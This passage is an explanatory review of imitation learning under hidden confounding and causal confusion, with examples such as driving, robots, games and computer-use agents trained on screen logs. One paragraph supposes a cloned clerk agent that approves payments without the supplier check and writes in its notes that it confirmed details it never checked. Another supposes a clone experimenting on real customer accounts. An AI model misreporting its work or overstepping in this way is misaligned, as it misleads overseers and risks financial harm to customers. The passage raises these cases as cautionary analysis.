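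Some hidden influences are unknown even to the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of airline tickets. Pricing staff know about seasons and coming events, which the data omit. Actual prices also move with operating costs that the staff did not know when they set their margins. A policy cloned from the data copies these cost movements along with the staff's deliberate decisions. Shao and colleagues note that, without further assumptions, the expert's policy generally can't be recovered from such data. They assume that the noise from influences unknown to the expert is added to the action and affects only a limited number of steps. This lets them use earlier history as an instrument to recover a policy based on the recorded history.

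### What a log cannot settle

The failures described so far concern particular tasks, but they follow from a general limit. Bareinboim and colleagues add a third level, "imagining", to the distinction between seeing and doing. It covers questions about what would have happened if someone had acted differently in a past case, such as whether hard braking prevented an accident.

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Elias Bareinboim and co-authors published in 2022, concerns whether answers at one level of the hierarchy determine those at the next. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states it formally, describing a world by a structural causal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others and on chance. Many different models can produce the same observations. The theorem states that the worlds in which observations determine the effect of every intervention have measure zero,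 which means, roughly, that a world drawn at random has no chance of being one of them.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) strengthens the result for inferring the effects of interventions from observations. Without assumptions, the distribution of observations never determines all of these effects.

*The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures how much information about the effects of interventions is missing from observational data. In a family of simple models with n yes-or-no variables, specifying those effects may require additional information proportional to n², even with unlimited observational data. Doubling the number of variables roughly quadruples this gap.

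These theorems apply only to learning every effect at once without any assumptions. An analyst can still estimate one particular effect where unconfoundedness and overlap hold.

Yu proves a similar result for the kind of log used to train agents, and gives two separate reasons why observations can fail to determine an action's effect. People may never have taken the action, or the log may omit something that influences both the action and the outcome. A coin flip is enough to construct an example of the second case.

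A person tosses a coin with result Z (0 or 1) and chooses the action A to match. The log records A and the outcome Y but not Z. In world 1 the action determines the outcome, so Y = A. In world 2 the coin determines the outcome, so Y = Z and the action has no effect.

| | World 1 (Y = A) | World 2 (Y = Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of log with action 0 and outcome 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Share of log with action 1 and outcome 1 | 50% | 50% |
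| Chance that Y = 1 if an agent sets A to 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Chance that Y = 1 if an agent sets A to 0 | 0% | 50% |

The logs are identical because A and Z always agree while the person is choosing. Both actions are common, so an overlap check would not reveal a problem. The worlds behave differently only when an agent chooses A without looking at the coin.

An agent can sometimes make a good decision without knowing what its actions cause. If its only goal is Y = 1, it can choose action 1 in either world and lose nothing. But if action 1 also carries a penalty of 0.25, the agent can't tell from the log which action is better. Action 1 is better in world 1, where it is worth 0.75 and the alternative is worth 0, but worse in world 2, where it is worth 0.25 and the alternative is worth 0.5.

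Yu's separate proof that every learner limited to observations must sometimes lose relies on an action nobody took, not on a hidden reason. In the log, people always take a familiar action that succeeds half the time. The untried action always succeeds in one possible world and always fails in the other. If an agent tries it with probability p, its success rate is (1 − p)/2 below the best possible in the first world and p/2 below in the second, so it loses at least a quarter in one of them. A cloned agent never tries it, so it loses a half in the first world. The two companies in the server example show that hidden reasons can also make some loss unavoidable, even when both actions are common in the log.

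### Matching an expert without knowing any effects

An agent can imitate people well without knowing what its actions cause. If the people in the log based their decisions only on information that the agent also receives, a perfect clone takes each action as often as they did in each situation, and the world responds as it did to them. Yu proves that the clone's trajectories then have the same distribution as theirs, so it does equally well on any measure of success. For example, a clone of the people who always took the familiar action does as well as they did, regardless of what the untried action would have done.

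Learning is harder when the agent sees less than the expert did. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example based on drone recordings of motorway traffic. The drone captures each car's position and speed, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver behind also uses. In a simplified version with yes-or-no variables, the right action depends on the light, which is on half the time regardless of what the drone sees. The driver always acts correctly, but a clone that perfectly reproduces how often the driver takes each action is right only half the time, because it chooses without seeing the light.

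Zhang and colleagues give an exact condition for when imitation is possible. It requires a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Remove the arrows that leave the action X. The agent can match the expert if it sees some set of variables Z that makes X independent of the outcome Y in this altered diagram. The policy to use is then

π(x | z) = P(x | z)

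In other words, among cases with the same Z, an observer must be able to learn nothing about the outcome from the expert's choice beyond what the action itself causes. The tail light violates this condition because it affects both the driver's action and the outcome. If drivers reacted to the light but it did not affect the outcome, cloning from the drone data would succeed.

If no suitable Z exists, imitation is impossible in at least one world consistent with the diagram, but the frequencies in a particular log may still rule that world out. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where the diagram alone doesn't guarantee that imitation is possible, but the recorded frequencies show that always taking one fixed action succeeds 82% of the time, as often as the expert does.

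Imitating an expert is therefore a different problem from working out what the actions do. In the box game, opening either box is known to yield the prize half the time, but no policy can match the expert without access to the prize's location. Conversely, nobody can learn the effect of any action from a log that omits outcomes, but a clone trained on that log will still do as well as the expert if the log contains everything the expert used.

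The condition can also require an agent to ignore something it sees. In another driving example, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car in the next lane. The weather affected both that braking and the outcome, but not the expert's actions. A clone that used the other car's braking therefore made its own actions depend on the weather. The distance between this clone's distribution of outcomes and the expert's was 0.29, compared with 0.002 for a clone that ignored the braking.

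*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the condition to a series of actions. Each action needs its own set of variables, and the analyst can check these sets by working backwards from the last action. Doing this exactly is impractical for tasks with a thousand steps, so Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, used only a fixed window of recent steps. On simulated robot tasks with hidden influences such as wind, their two new methods averaged 90% of the expert's success rate, while methods that ignored the causal diagram failed almost completely.

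This is good evidence that choosing the right inputs matters, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers built the hidden influences into the tasks, so they knew the diagram, and their new methods also let the agent practise in the environment. Cloning with the correct variables achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium-sized maze and 71% in a large one, but only 31% when a humanoid robot walked through a maze for more than a thousand steps. Tagor and colleagues attribute the decline to small errors that accumulate until the robot reaches situations the demonstrations don't cover.

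### How far this applies to computer use

These experiments used games and simulated vehicles or robots, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that operate computers, but they suggest when such agents are at risk. According to Ortega and colleagues, self-delusion has little effect when observations are rich enough to reveal the hidden fact. Vuorio and colleagues add that the danger grows as more of the information about the hidden fact comes from what the expert did rather than from how the world responds. Copying an expert who always acts the same way in a world with unpredictable results is therefore particularly risky.

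Much routine computer work looks safe by this standard, because software responds quickly and predictably. The screen also shows the document, the customer's message and often the instructions, and a longer record of earlier screens would show more of what the person knew.

The most common hidden reason in a screen recording is probably the person's goal, and it is usually harmless. Suppose half the people who open an invoice intend to pay it and half intend to archive it. The goal affects what they do next, but not how the software responds. A clone that starts to fill in the payment form should infer from this that it is paying the invoice, and carry on. Its trajectories will then resemble those in the log. If it treated its own steps as uninformative about the goal, it might switch to archiving halfway through. The advice to treat actions as interventions applies to hidden facts about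 the world, and following it for goals too could make an agent incoherent.

Information that isn't on the screen is a more serious problem when it also affects the result. Consider a clerk who phones suppliers to check any change of bank details, and approves a payment only if the supplier confirms it. If the log contains only the screen, the clerk seems to approve ordinary-looking requests, and the approvals almost always turn out well. An agent trained to copy the clerk would approve requests at the same rate without phoning anyone. It might even write that it had confirmed the details, because the clerk's notes always said so, and then treat its own note as evidence that the payment was safe. If the payment went to the wrong account, the screen might not show it until the real supplier complained weeks later.

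One-time codes are an intermediate case. A person reads the code from a phone and types it correctly, so a clone may learn to type a plausible code and expect to get in, like the model with the padlock. If the code is wrong, an error message appears immediately, but a log of people who had the right code contains few examples of how to respond to it.

Cloning from screen recordings is therefore likely to be much less reliable for decisions that depend on outside information than for individual steps in an interface. An average score for predicting actions could hide this problem, because those decisions may involve few clicks but account for many of the consequences. Developers could reduce the problem by also recording calls and messages, but the petition against Meta's recording programme suggests that employees may not accept much more monitoring. Asking staff to write a short reason for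 each important decision would be less intrusive and would supply the information the agent most needs.

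## Policies that copy signals which merely accompany an action

A cloned policy can fail even when the log records everything the person used, because the policy may rely on something else that usually accompanies the right action. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on images of the road and the dashboard can predict the driver's braking from the light. When that model drives, it does not brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car brakes. A model trained without the dashboard in view has to rely on the road, and drives well.

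### How a low training error leads to failure

The by-product can also be the policy's own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. Suppose the recording has 100 steps, and the driver brakes for the first 50 and accelerates for the rest. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong at one step. A policy that responds to the light but misclassifies it 2% of the time is wrong at about two. Training therefore favours the copying policy, and so does a test on held-out recordings. But if the car starts at the light with its brakes on, the copying policy will never move it, while the policy that responds to the light will set off almost as soon as the light turns green.

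In the recording, the previous action came from a driver who was watching the light, so it was good evidence of the light's colour. When the policy drives, the previous action is its own, so it is only as reliable as the information the policy used to choose it. If the policy brakes by mistake, that action then makes it more likely to brake again.

The log contains the information a policy needs to avoid simply repeating the previous action. At one step, the light is green and the driver accelerates after braking at the step before. A policy that fitted every step perfectly would accelerate there too. But repeating the previous action is already right at the other 99 steps, so learning the exception would reduce the training error only slightly.

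Human reaction times can also make a clone fail, even when the probabilities it learns are exactly right. Suppose the log has 20 frames per second and the driver takes half a second to react to a green light. There are then ten frames in which the light is green and the previous action was to brake, and the driver accelerates only in the last. A clone that sees only the current frame and the previous action should learn to accelerate with 10% probability in this situation. If it samples its actions from the learned probabilities, it will set off after half a second on average, but if it always takes the most likely action, it will never set off.

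### Experiments with extra inputs

De Haan and colleagues tested whether extra information could make a policy trained to imitate an expert perform worse, using two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. They trained two groups of policies with the same network design and demonstrations, but gave one group the expert's previous action as an additional input. In the Atari games, this input was a small digit drawn on the screen. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others did but scored fewer points.

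In an earlier study of driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, giving a policy the car's recent path improved its prediction score from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better), but the distance it drove fell from 269 to 145. Average collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5 and interventions from 1.3 to 2.9. Both counts varied widely between runs, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

Wen and colleagues looked for direct signs of copying in six simulated robot tasks. Their clones saw the last two observations, which are often enough for a network to infer the previous action. The researchers trained a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In every task, this network predicted the clone's actions more accurately than the expert's. For the humanoid, the prediction error was 0.69 for the expert and 0.02 for the clone. The clones whose actions were most predictable relative to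 the expert's also tended to earn the least reward, and some clones trained to make a robot run never started to move.

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in a driving simulator. The policies received a camera image and the car's speed. A stopped car in the training data almost always stayed stopped in the next frame, so the policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. Some stopped the car and never set off again. The paper calls this the inertia problem. It caused more failures in policies trained on more data. The table shows results on empty streets for policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of driving.

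| Test conditions | Success, 10 hours | Success, 100 hours | Out of time, 10 hours | Out of time, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 96% | 1% | 2% |
| New weather | 99% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| New town | 66% | 72% | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather | 91% | 55% | 4% | 42% |

The drop from 91% to 55% appears only when both the town and the weather are new. In the new town with familiar weather, the policy with more data did better. Results also varied widely between training runs. Each figure is an average of three runs of the benchmark, which evens out randomness in the simulator but not in training. The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian, so it may sometimes have stopped for reasons the camera did not show.

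Codevilla and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to use visual cues such as traffic lights. With 10 hours of data, this raised success in the new town and weather from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic.

They suspected that extra data did harm because it was too repetitive, but that may not be the whole explanation. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) drew small and large datasets from the same source for two simulated robot tasks. Policies trained on the larger datasets performed slightly worse.

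### Causal error or distribution shift?

De Haan and colleagues describe the failure as a causal error. Earlier events influence both the policy's current input and the expert's current action, so the two can be correlated even if the input does not cause the action. They argue that a robust policy should model P(action | do(input)), which is how the expert would act if someone set the input from outside. For example, a driver would not brake because someone switched on the dashboard light by hand.

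The paper also proposed a way to find the true causes. The method trains one network to act with any subset of its inputs, runs it with different subsets, and keeps the subset that earns the most reward. After a few dozen runs on the two control tasks, it had identified the correct inputs. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the digit.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, replied that the problem is covariate shift rather than a causal one. Covariate shift means that the inputs a policy meets in use differ from those in its training data. The policy's own mistakes cause the shift, because each action affects its next input. They argued that the previous state and action are in the data, so they are not hidden confounders. Ordinary cloning would therefore learn the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation and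 a model flexible enough to represent the expert.

This feedback can turn a small error rate into many mistakes. If a policy disagrees with the expert at 1% of steps in the training data, it would make Tε = 1 mistake over a task of T = 100 steps, provided its inputs stayed like those in training. But if one mistake takes the policy somewhere the expert never went, it may be wrong at every later step. The worst-case bound is then T²ε = 100, or a mistake at every step.

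Spencer and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty:

- In easy problems, the model can represent the expert's policy, and more data should bring its error to zero.
- In hard problems, the model can't represent the expert and also reaches situations the expert never visited, so it needs further help from the expert.
- In between, the model is imperfect but the expert visited every relevant situation at least occasionally. Developers can then run the policy in a simulator to see which situations it meets, and give more weight to the expert's actions in those situations.

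They also tested plain cloning on seven standard control tasks, with 25 expert demonstrations each. It usually came close to the expert, scoring 3,258 against the expert's 3,554 in one task and 4,605 against 4,487 in another. They concluded that these benchmarks are too easy to show the problem. They also repeated some experiments in which other researchers, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different models.

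The two accounts largely overlap. According to both, the policy fails because its own actions change its inputs, and removing the dashboard light will help. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a common cause of the braking and the light, so it can describe hidden confounders and causal confusion with the same mathematics. The difference between them still matters in practice, because a policy can learn to respond to a hazard only if the camera shows it.

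To separate the accounts, a researcher could change only the suspected signal, for example by switching the dashboard light on or off in a recorded scene and leaving the road unchanged. If the policy's action changes, the policy is relying on the light. If the action stays the same but the policy still fails after drifting into an unfamiliar part of the road, general covariate shift is the better explanation.

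In another test, Park and Levine removed the shortage of data by using a scripted robot controller that imitates features of human demonstrations, such as smooth movements and occasional mistakes. The controller generates demonstrations fast enough for a policy to train on a continuous stream of new ones. Policies that saw the previous 24 states predicted the controller's actions better than policies that saw only the current state, but could perform worse at the task itself. Overfitting can't explain this, since the training data never ran out.

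The result doesn't settle the dispute. Spencer and colleagues' argument requires data that cover every situation, and even unlimited demonstrations may leave out the situations a policy reaches through its mistakes. Park and Levine consider both copying and general distribution shift possible. Their controller can supply a correct action in any state a policy reaches, so a useful next experiment would alter only the history in those states and measure how much the policy's errors change.

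Some gaps between training and use do not involve a shortcut. Developers traced one such gap in a game-playing model partly to video compression, which affected the training recordings but not the live game.

### Does scale help?

In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) studied whether larger models and datasets reduce causal confusion. They collected more than 8,300 hours of people playing dozens of 3D games, recorded at 20 frames per second with every key press and mouse movement. They trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on subsets of the data, the largest containing about 7,000 hours.

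They began with a toy driving problem. The input shows whether there is an obstacle and whether the brake light is on from the previous step, along with three meaningless random numbers. The right policy is to brake only for obstacles, but obstacles last for several steps, so the brake light also predicts braking. The researchers measured

c = log P(brake | obstacle, light off) − log P(brake | no obstacle, light on)

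A policy that brakes 90% of the time in the first case and 10% of the time in the second scores about 2.2. A policy that follows the light has a negative score, and a perfect policy has an infinite score.

Networks with more layers learned the right policy faster. A linear network made no progress in training, although a simple linear rule solves the problem. This complicates Spencer and colleagues' easy case, because training may not find the expert's policy in a reasonable time even when the model can represent it.

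A real game has no simple list of causes, so for the large models Yue and colleagues measured how much each relied on the images rather than on the record of past actions. They replaced each frame with a 50% probability, using frames from other scenes in the same game, and left the actions unchanged. The score is

score = Σ KL(f(o, a) ‖ f(õ, a))

where f gives the model's probabilities for the next action, o and õ are the original and altered frames, and a is the sequence of past actions. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. A model that only copied past actions would score zero.

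The score generally rose with model and dataset size, except when the dataset had only about 30 million frames. It also kept rising during training, even after the model had begun to overfit, so at some points a model trained on 30 million frames scored higher than the same model trained on 500 million. The main comparison avoids this by using the version of each model that best predicted held-out actions.

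The study is good evidence that larger models trained on more data rely more on the images, but weaker evidence that they respond to the right things in them. In a shooting game, a flash appears after the player fires. A model that fired whenever a flash appeared would depend heavily on the images and could score well, despite making the dashboard-light mistake. A high score is not always desirable either. Yue and colleagues could have prevented copying by withholding past actions, but they found that models given past actions played more like people, partly because they held keys down for longer.

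The effect of depth is also hard to isolate in the large models. From smallest to largest, they had 10, 20, 9 and 22 layers, so the 600-million-parameter model was the shallowest. The training data included some corrections, less than 1% of the total, from people who took over when a model got stuck. These corrections show how to recover from a model's own mistakes, so the data were not purely a log of ordinary play.

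Larger models played modestly better. The largest model completed a racing circuit in 36.8 seconds on average and the smallest in 41.1, but the smallest model's times had a standard deviation of 8.8 seconds. In a simple shooting game, the largest model scored 26.6 on average and the smallest 25.3. Human judges generally preferred the larger models' play. All these comparisons used models trained on the full dataset, so they do not show whether a higher causality score leads to better play.

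### A shortcut that more data does not remove

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) describes a case where more data would not remove the shortcut. The method is meant to improve a robot without retraining its main model. When the robot makes a mistake, a human operator takes over, and a small additional network learns to correct the main model's actions. If the main model proposes action b and the operator chooses h, the target correction Δ is h − b.

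It seems natural to show the small network the action it has to correct. Guo and colleagues prove that this defeats the purpose. The error in training is

Δ − (h − b) = (b + Δ) − h

The right-hand side is the error of a policy that predicts the operator's whole action. If the network receives b, the main model's proposal, as an input, it can cancel b exactly, and the task becomes ordinary cloning. Suppose the operator moves the gripper 3 mm to the right. The correct adjustment is −2 mm if the main model proposed 5 mm, and −5 mm if it proposed 8 mm. The network can learn the rule "3 minus the proposal", but it must then infer the 3 from the images without the main model's knowledge, which means learning the task from a few corrections.

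In simulated tests of placing a soft pad on a target, the main model succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a correction network that received only the size of the proposed action, not the action itself, raised this to 95%. When the network also received the action, success fell to 40%, although the average overlap between the pad and the target still rose from 39% to 51%. The number of trials was small.

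Guo and colleagues write that this shortcut is the exact solution to the training problem, "which no amount of data removes". More data might still remove the robot's failures, even though the shortcut remains. Their theorem shows that the network becomes an ordinary clone of the operator, which could perform well with enough varied corrections and a large enough network.

The two studies therefore don't conflict. In the games, a past action merely predicts the next one well, and that prediction fails whenever the player does something new. More data contain more of these moments, and a larger model can learn more from them. In the robot, the proposed action is part of the target itself, so every correction rewards the network for cancelling it. Developers can avoid this shortcut by changing the network's inputs, which is much easier than collecting enough data to learn the whole task again.

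### Where scale stops helping

Developers of computer-use agents should expect similar by-products on screen. A dialogue box stays open after someone clicks a button, and a ticket may change to "escalated" when an employee begins writing to a manager. An agent that had learned to write to the manager only after the label changed might never escalate anything. FDM-1 also receives its past actions as input, so it could plausibly learn to copy them, although its results on real tasks show that it doesn't simply repeat itself.

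Developers can test for this by editing the label in a screenshot and checking whether the agent's next action changes. They can also record what people attend to. *GABRIL* (2025), for example, uses records of where people looked to discourage cloned agents from relying on irrelevant parts of an image.

Scale can help in the dashboard-light example because the pedestrian is in the image, but it can't make up for a log that omits the reason for a person's action. Spencer and colleagues accept that an unobserved confounder would cause poor performance even with unlimited data.

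Both problems could occur in the server example. Suppose a restart takes several steps, and a maintenance notice appears after the first. A small model might learn to continue a restart whenever it sees the notice, and so never begin one. If the log records severity, a larger model trained on a larger log could learn when to start, because it would see more cases where staff began a restart for a severe fault before any notice appeared. If the log omits severity, those cases look the same as the mild faults that staff left alone, so a model of any size would be unable to tell when to start.

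## Learning from logs of people who experiment

Even when a log omits what determines whether a restart will help, an agent could find out by restarting some servers, leaving others alone and comparing the results. People also learn by experimenting. Someone new to a program clicks an unfamiliar button, sees what changes and presses undo, and an engineer changes one setting at a time until a fault disappears. A log of such work records deliberate interventions and their results, so an agent might learn from it how to experiment, then run its own experiments after deployment. This possibility is the strongest argument for passive training, in which an agent learns from a fixed log and cannot act.

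### How a log can teach experimentation

In the earlier example of a person who copied a coin toss, we could not tell from the log whether the action or the coin determined the outcome. An agent could test this by choosing action 1 five times without looking at the coin. If the action determines the outcome, the outcome will be 1 every time. If the coin does, the probability of five 1s in a row is 1 in 32. An agent that initially considered the two explanations equally likely should, after seeing five 1s, give the coin explanation a probability of about 3%. The agent could have learned to run such a test from records of people investigating other systems.

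Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, turned this idea into a formal argument. Suppose an expert meets a series of unfamiliar systems, each with variables X₁ to Xₙ. In each one, the expert intervenes on every variable in turn and then uses the results to pursue a goal:

do(X₁ = x₁), do(X₂ = x₂), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), then the best action for the goal

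The experiments follow a fixed routine, so a clone can easily learn to perform them. Once they are over, the clone's own history contains everything the expert would have used to choose the final action, so in principle the clone can choose equally well.

Self-delusion is not a problem here, because the expert starts out knowing no more about the system than the agent does, and the order of the experiments carries no information about the system. In the box game, by contrast, the expert already knew where the prize was and had no reason to experiment.

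### Tests on unfamiliar causal structures

Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument on simulated systems of five variables, A to E. Every episode used a new system, with different links between the variables. The agent could make five interventions, each setting one variable to 4 or −4. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and chose another intervention to achieve it. The agent learned by behaviour cloning from demonstrations by a program that experimented on each variable and then acted optimally.

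In the training systems, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated because something else influenced both. In the test systems, D was the main influence on E, so the agent had to discover and then use a link that no demonstration had contained. It achieved close to the best possible reward.

The researchers also compared the agent's final choices with those of four simple rules, because a rule of thumb might have done just as well. One rule repeated whichever intervention had produced the highest value of the goal variable. Another picked the intervention that had changed the goal variable most, and reversed its sign if the goal variable had decreased. The other two used only correlations with the goal variable, one taking each variable separately and the other adjusting for the remaining variables. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better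 than those of any rule.

The agent could also adapt its experiments to a cue. In a version with ten variables, the cue showed which five mattered, and the agent learned to try each of those once and leave the rest alone, even for combinations that never appeared in training. In another test, an agent trained on linear systems earned over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones.

The agent needed varied training data to do well on unfamiliar systems. The main experiments allowed 1,277 different patterns of links. With 428, the agent did worse, and with 195 it did poorly and showed signs of overfitting.

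The agent had learned how to find out what its actions do, but it did not know the effects in advance. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments from both training and testing, performance was much worse. Letting the agent watch the system without intervening helped, but far less than letting it experiment.

### Explanations as extra evidence

In another of the tasks, the agent saw objects that varied in colour, shape and texture. It earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these features, and the feature that mattered changed from episode to episode. The agent had three trials to work out which feature it was, using a magic wand that could change an object's features. During training it also had to predict short explanations, for example that an object was correct because its shape was unique. Agents trained without the explanations learned much less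 effectively.

Explanations could even determine which feature agents used when the actions and rewards didn't show which one mattered. In one version, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once. The agents later had to choose between objects that were each unique in only one of these features. Those that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about another feature followed that feature. The rewards fitted all these explanations equally well, so the agents were relying on the content of the explanations. A log in which people explain their actions wrongly could therefore mislead an agent.

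Language models train on large amounts of text in which people describe experiments, results and reasons. Lampinen and colleagues therefore gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games in which two of the three features mattered, and the model then had to play a game in which the third mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

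The model did worse when the player in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right feature. The drop was largest when the new feature was texture, which the player always tested last. In that case, no example showed a test of texture or more than one failed experiment.

### How well later models choose experiments

Chinchilla is now several generations old, and the demonstrations in these tests followed simple routines. Later studies examine whether language models can choose their own experiments.

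Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested whether GPT-4o could work out hidden programs, formal languages and equations from examples of their behaviour. Given random examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while a Bayesian method kept improving. GPT-4o did considerably better when it could choose its own tests, but a second copy given the record of those tests and their results did worse than the copy that had chosen them. The tests were not consistently more informative for the Bayesian method either, so much of the benefit seems to have come from GPT-4o checking its own current guess.

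A model can also make accurate predictions without working out the causes. In *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model adjusts the properties of one simulated crystal and must predict the resonance frequency of another that obeys the same hidden equations. In tasks with six variables, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time from observations alone, but scored only 0.47 out of 1 for identifying the causal links. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% and its score for the links rose to 0.80.

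Yang and colleagues also gave a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, a well-chosen series of interventions and their results. Its accuracy on four-variable systems rose from 48% to 90%, but it identified the links less well than when it chose interventions itself. When models chose their own interventions, they tended to stop too early, using only about half of those available. The unsuccessful models settled on explanations that contradicted data they had already collected. Having the model check its explanation against the data raised accuracy from 48% to 60%.

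Another common weakness is to test only cases that fit the current guess. Suppose a model knows that 2, 4, 6 satisfies a hidden rule and guesses that the rule is "increasing even numbers". It would learn little from trying 8, 10, 12, but trying 1, 2, 3 could show that the guess is too narrow. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on such puzzles and found that all of them favoured confirming tests. Instructions to consider opposites or alternatives helped, raising the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned at length before answering. Confirming tests can expose a guess that is too broad, but most of the hidden rules in this study were broad.

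Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models on 72,000 recorded tests, including some from games that nobody had solved. The trained models discovered more rules without special instructions. They also did better on a different task, working out which objects switch on a machine, although instructions written for that task helped more. This supports the central claim of the 2023 work, because supervised learning on a fixed record improved how models experimented in a new setting. But the record came from language models, and the demonstrations for Lampinen and colleagues' agents came from programs, so neither study shows how much an agent would learn from recordings of people at work.

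The most encouraging recent results come from simulated chemistry. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) tested whether ten models could work out in five rounds which of 20 mechanisms governed a reaction. In each round, the model chose the starting concentrations, and a program calculated how well each mechanism fitted the results so far. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 outperformed two standard methods, one that spreads experiments evenly across the possible conditions and one that adapts to earlier results. A planner that could simulate every mechanism before choosing an experiment did better still.

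The weaker models could usually tell which mechanisms remained plausible, but they had more trouble designing a test to separate them. For example, one model needed to find out whether a catalyst's activation was reversible, but it proposed adding some of the reaction's product, which would not directly test this. Kuroki and colleagues told nine models to reason through the problem in four explicit steps. The models' written predictions improved, but their accuracy did not clearly change.

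An agent also has to act on what it finds. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports that agents consistently came across solutions while exploring their environments but rarely used them. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than the ones these studies tested and may well experiment better.

### When experimenting is not an option

This approach can work with a real log only if the log covers varied problems and shows people experimenting. After deployment, the agent must also get timely feedback and be able to make mistakes without serious harm.

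A log from a single company may show staff solving the same few problems in the same few systems. An agent can then learn the answers without learning how anyone found them, much as the agent trained on 195 patterns overfitted. When the problems are more varied, the method of investigation is what they still have in common. Jiang (2022) found in *Actively learning to learn causal relationships* that people, too, carry over what related causal problems have in common and use it to learn from later ones.

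The log may also contain few experiments. Experienced staff already know what most buttons do, so recordings of their work mainly show them using that knowledge. A developer who keeps only quick, successful trajectories will remove many of the failed trials that remain, although the Chinchilla results suggest that failed trials are useful. A screen recording may leave out why it was safe to experiment. If people try things freely because they know they are using a test account, but the recording doesn't show this, a clone could learn to experiment on real customers' accounts.

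Slow or noisy feedback makes experiments much less useful. In the five-variable simulations, results were immediate, and a single trial could reveal a strong effect because the random noise in each variable typically had a standard deviation of only about 0.7, compared with an intervention of 4. By contrast, an agent that assigned job training places at random in 1976 would have had to wait about two years for the men's 1978 earnings, and it would have learned almost nothing from one man's earnings. Even LaLonde's sample of 722 men gave an imprecise benchmark. An experiment would need roughly 1,600 men to have an 80% chance of detecting the benchmark effect of $886 at the usual 5% significance level.

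Some mistakes are also too serious to make even once. A person can close a menu opened by accident, but may be unable to recover a payment to a fraudster or restore deleted records. The clerk who phones suppliers about changed bank details can't safely test whether a request is genuine by paying it and waiting for a complaint. An agent in the clerk's position would need a copy of the system to practise on, a small trial that people had designed, or reliable knowledge from elsewhere.

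### Does a robust agent need a causal model?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent able to cope with a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. If agents trained on logs turned out to be this robust, they would already have learned the relevant effects, and experiments might seem unnecessary.

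The proof works by reconstructing the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly predicting whether a server will overheat. With the fan off, the server overheats 70% of the time. An observer tells the agent that there is a probability q that the fan is off and everything else is normal, and that otherwise someone has cooled the server so that it can't overheat. The overall chance of overheating is then 0.7q. The best prediction changes from "no" to "yes" when this chance passes one half, at q = 5/7. By finding the value of q at which the agent changes its prediction, the observer can calculate the hidden probability:

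0.5 / q = 0.5 / (5/7) = 0.7

With the fan on, the server overheats 10% of the time. The observer uses this case with probability q, and otherwise has someone make the server overheat. The server then stays cool with probability 0.9q, so the agent changes its prediction at q = 5/9, where that probability is one half. The observer learns that the fan matters and by how much, without asking the agent about fans.

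The theorem applies under demanding conditions:

- The agent must do well after every change in a very large set. Any variable in the environment may take a new value, and several possible changes may be mixed at random, as in the fan example.
- The agent knows what has changed but gets no opportunity to practise afterwards.
- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. If one fixed policy were always best, an agent could follow it without understanding anything.
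- The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its reward. Predicting whether a server will overheat meets this condition, but restarting the server does not.

The agent's decisions determine the causal model exactly in almost all environments if they are always optimal. Slightly worse decisions determine an approximate model that may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would reveal a less complete model.

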